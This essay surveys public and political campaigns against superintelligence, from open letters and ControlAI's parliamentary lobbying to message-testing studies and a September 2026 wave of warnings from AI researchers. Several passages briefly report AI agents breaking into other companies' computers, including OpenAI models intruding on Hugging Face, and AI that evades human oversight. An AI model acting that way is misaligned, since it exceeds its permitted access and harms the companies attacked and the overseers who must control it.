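The last figure includes 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That is probably true, but the total is weak evidence of public demand. In the 1950s, a Japanese petition against nuclear weapons gathered more than 20 million signatures without the internet, in a country of about 90 million people.

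The signatories also had different reasons for wanting a ban. The statement's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. thezvi, who signed it, writes in the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that building superintelligence now would probably kill everyone. Someone worried mainly about jobs or the power of technology companies could sign the same text. The signatures therefore show wide opposition to superintelligence, but not necessarily wide agreement that it could cause extinction.

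A stronger objection than the odd mixture of names was that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who helped write a poll on SB 1047, argued that it didn't define superintelligence precisely enough for a court or explain how to make other countries comply. Supporters could answer that a short statement is meant to set a goal, and that legislators can work out the details. Some coverage was weary, like The Decoder's headline about the pause group being "back with another warning".

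People had reason to be weary after the pause letter. CBS News reported that no major company had heeded it and that Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told CBS that he had written to the heads of the big American developers but didn't expect them to sign. He hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government intervened. Celebrities could plausibly help, since they influence what people find embarrassing or admirable, but stigma is a slow and uncertain way to restrain a company.

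American opinion has divided along party lines despite the statement. Conservatives were about as worried about AI ending humanity in September 2026 as in 2023, while liberals had become much more worried. Bannon and Beck may have helped keep conservative concern from falling, but there is no good evidence that they raised it.

### How Congress used the statement

The clearest trace of the statement in legislation is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. The bill quotes the statement's demand almost in full and attributes it to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", without mentioning Harry, Meghan, Bannon or any entertainer. The celebrities had helped get the demand into the news, but Sanders evidently thought that scientists would be more persuasive in a bill. The bill does mention Musk,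 including his 2014 remark about "summoning the demon", but it also gives his wealth as $826.6 billion.

The bill used the statement to support a different policy, a halt to building AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on many problems, including unsafe AI products, lost jobs, electricity bills and the climate. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

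In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. It was stricter than the 2025 statement, because it would be permanent and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, justified the ban with recent cases of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers and with AI companies' broken promises, but didn't mention the statement. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was still unlikely to pass. Those employees were better witnesses than actors are, since they knew the technology and were arguing against their employers' commercial interests.

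### Popes and bishops

Religious leaders speak to large, organised communities that existed long before AI, and few people suspect them of having a financial interest in copyright. In a message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI. That June he told leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Pope Leo XIV said after his election in May 2025 that he chose his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had written about workers during the industrial revolution, and the new Pope saw AI as a similar challenge to human dignity, justice and labour.

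In May 2026, Pope Leo warned about AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, according to an article cited in Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A risk "to humanity" can mean damage to human dignity as well as extinction, and the popes have spoken more about work, war and dignity than about superintelligence.

Bishops in Britain have a more direct role, because 26 of them can sit in the House of Lords. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026) records one of them urging the government in January 2026 to support an international moratorium. The speech put the demand on the parliamentary record but couldn't bind ministers.

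Faith groups have also joined wider coalitions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has the support of the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum, SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. In its petition for the declaration, Ekō complains about spying, children's addiction to technology, energy bills and low-quality AI content, as well as the danger that AI could wipe people out. This range of concerns gives more groups a reason to join and stay in the coalition, but politicians could satisfy many of those groups without addressing superintelligence.

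### Entertainers and the September warnings

When the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, mentions Crow as a sign that the warning had reached the mainstream. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views after two days, and he had appeared widely in the news, so Crow was helping to spread a story that was already famous. Forlini also complained that Coxon hadn't told the public what to do, so celebrities who repeated his warning could pass on the fear but not a solution.

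Team Human's 2026 pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its leaders include online creators such as the science presenter Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt, and the campaign says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. That total must count many people more than once, and a subscriber may never see the pledge. The form asks signatories for a postcode so that the organisers can send each name to the right member of Congress, who would probably care more about a few hundred names from the district than about the worldwide subscriber total.

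## Campaigns aimed at lawmakers and campaigns aimed at voters

A campaign can ask voters to write to their representative, as Team Human does, or send its own staff to the representative's office. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, mostly sends staff. PauseAI, an international group that wants companies to stop training more powerful models, mostly organises protests. Because the two groups share much the same fear, comparing them gives some idea of what each approach can achieve.

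### ControlAI in Westminster

In December 2024 ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament. About three of its staff began emailing MPs and peers to ask for meetings, in which they explained why superintelligence could cause human extinction. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that by 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and 125 politicians had signed the campaign's statement. Of these, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and 93 in Parliament, split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, where the signatories made up about 7% of MPs. Nearly half of the politicians who weren't supporters before their meeting went on to sign.

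This assessment comes from members of a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft, so it isn't a neutral source. The signatures are easy to check because ControlAI names supporters on its website, but the success rate is the campaign's own figure. Politicians who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

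The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position and does not call for a ban. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority, say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Labour had made that promise before the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the aim was to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that staff began arguing for a prohibition as politicians came to understand the issue.

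The briefings soon influenced what politicians said in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. His question quoted a recent warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human oversight, according to the House of Lords Library briefing. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Several other peers cited the same warnings from scientists and company executives. Baroness Bennett was more sceptical. She said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and that she wanted to talk about power cuts and damaged cables.

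The minister, Lord Leong, replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether that gave developers of general-purpose AI "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that a single bill covering everything would be very difficult.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, also thanked ControlAI when he opened a debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Church Times report of that debate quotes Clement-Jones warning that there was no way to contain AI smarter than humans. In March, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. The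 Commons hadn't considered the amendment by early May.

In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) described growing support among London politicians that July, with Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leading the effort through ControlAI. On 8 September Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would also create criminal offences, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

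Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Their number was not far below the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May, so asking for a ban doesn't seem to have put off many supporters. The lawmakers also asked Burnham to pursue a treaty when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Sobel made the same request in an article.

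The government refused to back the bill. It was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without the government's support.

ControlAI therefore needed to persuade ministers, who can give an AI bill the parliamentary time that backbenchers can't, but it faced far more competition for ministers' attention. Official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. lgonza concedes that ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers.

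ControlAI also campaigned through the public. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with roughly two meetings per signature. Meetings were clearly better at winning over individual politicians, although emails from constituents may have made some politicians more willing to meet.

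lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. The comparison also includes a public campaign that achieved much more. In 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Eventually 412 MPs signed a motion for a climate law, the government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Most people had already accepted that climate change was a problem, and Friends of the Earth had many more staff than ControlAI. Still, the Big Ask ended in a binding law, and ControlAI has so far won debates, an amendment, a bill and a great many signatures.

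### Lobbying Congress before September 2026

Among people worried about catastrophic AI risk, campaigns aimed at lawmakers started earlier and had more money than campaigns aimed at voters. In July 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified about AI's dangers to a Senate subcommittee. That December, Senate leader Chuck Schumer held a private forum with "doomsday scenarios" in its title. The foundation Open Philanthropy, funded largely by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

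Many of these people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described "a small army" of them dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI, and reported that some observers considered the movement a cult. "Dominating" overstates their influence in Congress. In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed a framework for controlling extreme AI risks. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to federal testing, but neither proposal became law.

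ControlAI arrived later and with fewer people. With little more than one full-time employee in the United States, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers across all countries by March, and that its work had led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. One employee met about 100 Canadian lawmakers.

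Insiders had more success with President Biden's officials, who could write an executive order without Congress. A statute needs majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate, and few senators had heard from voters about the risk of extinction from AI.

Journalists also reported who was paying for the insiders' fellowships, which let opponents describe concern about extinction as a project of a few billionaires. The AI industry had its own billionaires and super PACs, but such coverage can do more harm to a campaign that claims to speak for humanity.

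### PauseAI and the London march

PauseAI held its first protest in 2023, outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Its largest was a march with another group, Pull the Plug, on 28 February 2026 through London's King's Cross area, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) puts the turnout at about 300 and, like PauseAI, describes the march as the largest protest specifically about AI safety up to that point. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, said that every protest the group holds is bigger than the last.

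In the years before the 1963 test ban, British marches against nuclear weapons drew up to 500 times as many people as PauseAI's London march. SmarterArticles treats the small turnout in London as a sign that people who say AI may destroy humanity don't act on that belief. That may be true, but one march is weak evidence for it. The article's polls are American, and most Londoners had probably never heard of the march. The nuclear campaign could also call on churches, trade unions and the Labour left, while PauseAI had no comparable organisations behind it.

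The protesters had some success in Parliament when they approached politicians directly. In August 2025 PauseAI published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. That December the MP who opened a debate on AI safety thanked Miller and another member of PauseAI for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). It's hard to say whether the marches helped. They may have shown politicians that PauseAI had real members, or the politicians may have liked its briefings.

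Campaigners have also looked for messengers conservatives would trust. Humans First, led by Amy Kremer, a longtime supporter of Donald Trump, published a letter in 2026 calling for careful regulation of AI. In *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Even if conservatives' concern is sincere, such suspicion could put off the voters this kind of group hopes to reach.

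### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence would want. They also argue that almost any goal it ended up with would be easier to pursue without humans in the way. They call for a treaty to halt development everywhere, enforced by military strikes as a last resort.

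The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, but reviewers were divided. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual, and Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, called it "tendentious and rambling". Some people with government experience endorsed it, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and former national security officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended it even though he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, and he acknowledged that his doubt might be a failure of imagination.

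Such endorsements probably matter more to an official deciding whether to take a meeting than to someone choosing a book in a shop. A nonfiction book can make the bestseller list by selling several thousand copies in a week, so most Americans who came across this one will have seen only its title.

Others in the field tried to reach people who don't read books about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a drive to convince "the masses", partly through social media. One of its leading figures, Jeffrey Ladish, had founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. He decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. Ladish appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in *The AI Doc* trailer, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Sanders later introduced bills against new data centres and superintelligence.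 The video shows that a campaign aimed at voters can easily involve lawmakers too.

### What the message tests found

A blunt title gets noticed, but it may not persuade anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, use "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that most people are likely to dismiss. They propose three psychological barriers:

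- Reminders of death make people anxious, so they avoid the subject or cling to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic.
- People remember and care about things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

To find out which messages work, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

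Messages about jobs did best on average. The three messages about children came second and had the most consistent results. Messages about existential risk came last on average. They ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking can't show how many people a message would persuade to act. One of the 18 messages would come last whether all of them or none of them made people want to act. The researchers wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only choices between sentences. Only three of those sentences represented the argument about extinction. People in the focus groups cared about losing work, but they rarely connected it to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which complicates the result for jobs.

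The test provides even less evidence about the three barriers, because it ranked messages without testing why people liked them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. So did messages about children, even though focus groups discussing that theme kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A large replication project also failed to reproduce a classic finding about how reminders of death affect people's beliefs. A lack of personal connection looks like a better explanation for the extinction messages' weaker results, since everyone knows a child or has worried about money.

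The researchers are also campaigners. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. A result that favours warnings about everyday harms supports the strategy they recommend. But they say warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they did not obviously want those warnings to fail. They wrote that concern about losing control had held steady at around 60%, which is hard to reconcile with Seismic's claim that it fell to 36%.

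A British trial supports part of their conclusion. Social Change Lab, a research group, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where the top theme, environmental damage, scored 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction scored 14. Tests in two countries have now put extinction at or near the bottom, but their results differ on which theme should replace it.

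The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different worry, that stories about extinction distract people from harms that are already happening. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but didn't reduce their concern about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

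A headline was enough to raise concern, which undercuts the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. But reporting concern in a survey is much easier than taking political action, and neither study shows that the effect of a message lasts. Together, the studies suggest that a campaign can talk about extinction without harming other causes, but shouldn't expect the subject to mobilise many people.

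ControlAI's experience shows that a message that fails with the public can still work on politicians. Nearly half of the politicians it met signed a statement that mentioned extinction. They had a whole meeting in which to ask questions, while voters in message tests saw one sentence on a screen, and thinking about national dangers is part of a politician's job. A campaign aimed at lawmakers therefore has little reason to stop mentioning extinction just because it tests badly with voters.

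### Whether support for other causes carries over

Seismic's strategy works only if voters who care about jobs and children demand rules that also limit catastrophic risk. None of the message tests measured whether they would. A respondent who found a message about children compelling might support independent testing of frontier models, or might want only a ban on companion chatbots for under-18s.

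A child safety campaign could lead to an AI regulator with powers to inspect models and demand reports of incidents, which would also be useful against catastrophic risk. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Much of the pressure for it came from the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017 after seeing material about self-harm on social media. The Act, passed in 2023, covers much more than self-harm material and gives the regulator, Ofcom, broad powers over online platforms.

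But politicians can also respond to the popular complaint without addressing catastrophic risk. In the January debate in the Lords, Fairfax asked about AI that evades human control, and part of Leong's answer was that Ofcom should use its powers to keep chatbots safe for children. President Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety laws but not for laws on catastrophic risk. Job losses are even easier to address separately from extinction, because a government could pay for retraining, tax AI companies or raise unemployment benefits without making superintelligence any safer.

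Support for popular AI measures is most likely to help frontier AI safety when one decision affects both, as it did when the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws. By opposing the ban, parents and musicians also protected laws on frontier AI that they had no particular interest in. To repeat this, a campaign has to get testing and reporting requirements for frontier models into the same bill as the popular measures, and keep them there when companies offer to accept the rest of the bill.

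### How fear of AI helped to found OpenAI

Some people in AI safety regret that the warnings spread, because of how a few readers responded. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, argues that a machine much smarter than humans could take control of the future. Elon Musk recommended it that August and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also recommended the book and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

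On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would try to create the first general AI and treat safety as a basic requirement. Musk agreed, and they announced OpenAI in December. The emails became public after Musk sued the company.

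They are good evidence that fear of AI, and of Google in particular, helped to start OpenAI. They are weaker evidence of what Altman believed, because he was asking a rich man for support and knew what the man feared.

People worried about AI risk have helped several AI companies get started. Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up general AI, and that he had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then built some of the most capable models in the world.

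The usual reply is that the race would have happened even if nobody had feared extinction. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, and Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were already hiring leading researchers. Google employees published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and companies wanted it because it worked and could make money. Chips made for video games had already become powerful enough to train large networks.

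That reply is convincing about whether a race would have happened, but less so about when. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and hadn't released it, partly because it worried about its reputation. It announced a rival within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Without OpenAI, the race might have started some years later, and those years would have been useful for safety research. But the race's leaders might then have been people who had never thought about extinction and wouldn't have signed the 2023 statement.

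The damage, if there was any, came from a warning that reached a handful of wealthy technologists. Voters frightened of AI can't respond by founding a laboratory, so this history is a better argument against alarming powerful insiders than against informing the public. Much of the harm may also be in the past, since companies and governments already know that AI could be powerful. But a government can still reason as Altman did in 2015. When Vice President Vance was asked about a pause while discussing "AI 2027", he worried that China might not stop.

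## The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a thread on X accusing the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, as Constantin reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026).

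Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His accusation was more limited than many headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he didn't call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners".

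Less than 90 minutes after Coxon described what AI developers believe, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, so he could not easily be dismissed as a bitter former employee. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to ...". His post had 40 million views by 10 September, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

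Others soon voiced similar concerns. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Her colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

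The story reached television the next day, when PBS News Hour covered it and Coxon appeared on CNN. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", to which the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

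He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying it.

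Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step doesn't slow anything down by itself, but outsiders would need such access to verify that a company had slowed. The second step would slow companies down, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were legally difficult and needed government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

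Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now also develops AI, both responded favourably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between the major labs, but saw other forces still pushing them to go faster. The heads of these companies had held similar views before Coxon resigned. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, two days before Coxon resigned. Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

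None of the AI companies wanted to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed together, but one that slowed by itself could lose its business to the others. It estimates that about 40% of the US stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI.

### Why this warning spread

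More senior people had given similar warnings before. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares their departures with Coxon's and with an open letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July.

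| Warning | Views on X | Political response |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | None to compare, since he spoke to a newspaper | Bletchley summit and Biden's order within six months, with several other causes |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Nothing comparable to September 2026 |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Nothing comparable |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No figure | Nothing comparable, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
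| Coxon, September 2026 | More than 150 million in two days | Statements from both parties within 36 hours |

Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views rather than people, and one person can account for several. The ratios are therefore rough, but the gap is far too large to result from the counting method.

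Lichtenberg finds that politicians reacted to Coxon faster, and with more agreement between parties, than to any of the others. That seems right, but statements take little effort, and the slower reactions to the warnings of 2023 included a binding rule.

The July letter is the most useful comparison because it came only six weeks before Coxon's post and had far more prominent signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Nolan noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

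The Hugging Face incident can't fully explain why Coxon's warning spread so much further, since OpenAI had disclosed the incident a week before the letter came out. It probably did make his warning more believable, because he could point to an AI that had escaped human control, whereas Leike and Sharma had to ask people to imagine one. He also told *Wired* that such incidents had helped persuade him to speak out.

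As an explanation, anger at data centres has the same weakness. Lichtenberg reports that polls first showed majority opposition to them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Sharma's warning came as opinion was turning, which could explain why it did worse than Coxon's, but the anger was already there in July. It was also more about bills and land than extinction, so it is a better reason for politicians to attack AI companies than for people to share a post about the end of humanity.

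Visible progress in AI fits the dates slightly better. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the year's incidents and breakthroughs had made people more receptive to warnings than they were before. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. On the same day as Coxon's post, it published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. These events would have impressed journalists and people in the industry, but most of the public saw much less of the change. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes a typical manager who uses AI mainly as a search engine and for help with emails, and doesn't understand the excitement.

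An availability cascade, as Kuran and Sunstein describe it, could explain why attention grew so quickly once it started. Zeteo thought many of the employees who backed Coxon seemed to have been keeping their concerns to themselves, which fits the theory. But those employees knew far more about AI than almost anyone, so they weren't simply copying what others believed. The theory fits the politicians better, since Lambert suspects many of them took up the issue because it was gaining attention.

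The cascade theory can't predict which warning will take off, but some differences between the letter and Coxon's thread are clear. The letter was deliberately cautious. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi approves of its not spelling out the full danger, because that let people with different views sign. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". Coxon said that people might die and blamed two companies by name. He had given up money to say it, and a senior colleague confirmed the most frightening part almost immediately.

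The press also helped Coxon, who had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to share the thread, but doubts that anyone involved expected it to spread so far.

The most likely explanation is that by the summer the incident, the breakthroughs and the anger had created a large audience for a warning, and that Coxon's was the first one blunt and personal enough to reach it. Luck must have played some part too.

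Message tests had found extinction among the AI harms least likely to motivate people, yet a warning about extinction spread further than any other. Both results can be true, because looking at a post takes much less effort than contacting a representative. The tests also used anonymous sentences, while Coxon was an identifiable witness. His warning seems to have drawn attention more than it changed minds, given that Quinnipiac's figures on expected harm had moved little since March.

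### What Congress had ready

The day after Coxon's post, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu, another Democrat, renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the Senate campaign to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said the country needed guardrails.

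Several of the responses were under way before the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their ban on superintelligence on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The British MP's proposed ban that Lichtenberg counts as a reaction to Coxon was probably Alex Sobel's bill, which ControlAI had already drafted and Sobel introduced the same day. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week, so they must have written most of it by then.

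Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals in the two chambers to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. As in Kingdon's account of policymaking, the proposed solutions already existed when the warnings came.

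Sanders and Casar published their bill on 23 September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system. Cappelletti quotes two supporters from inside the industry. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

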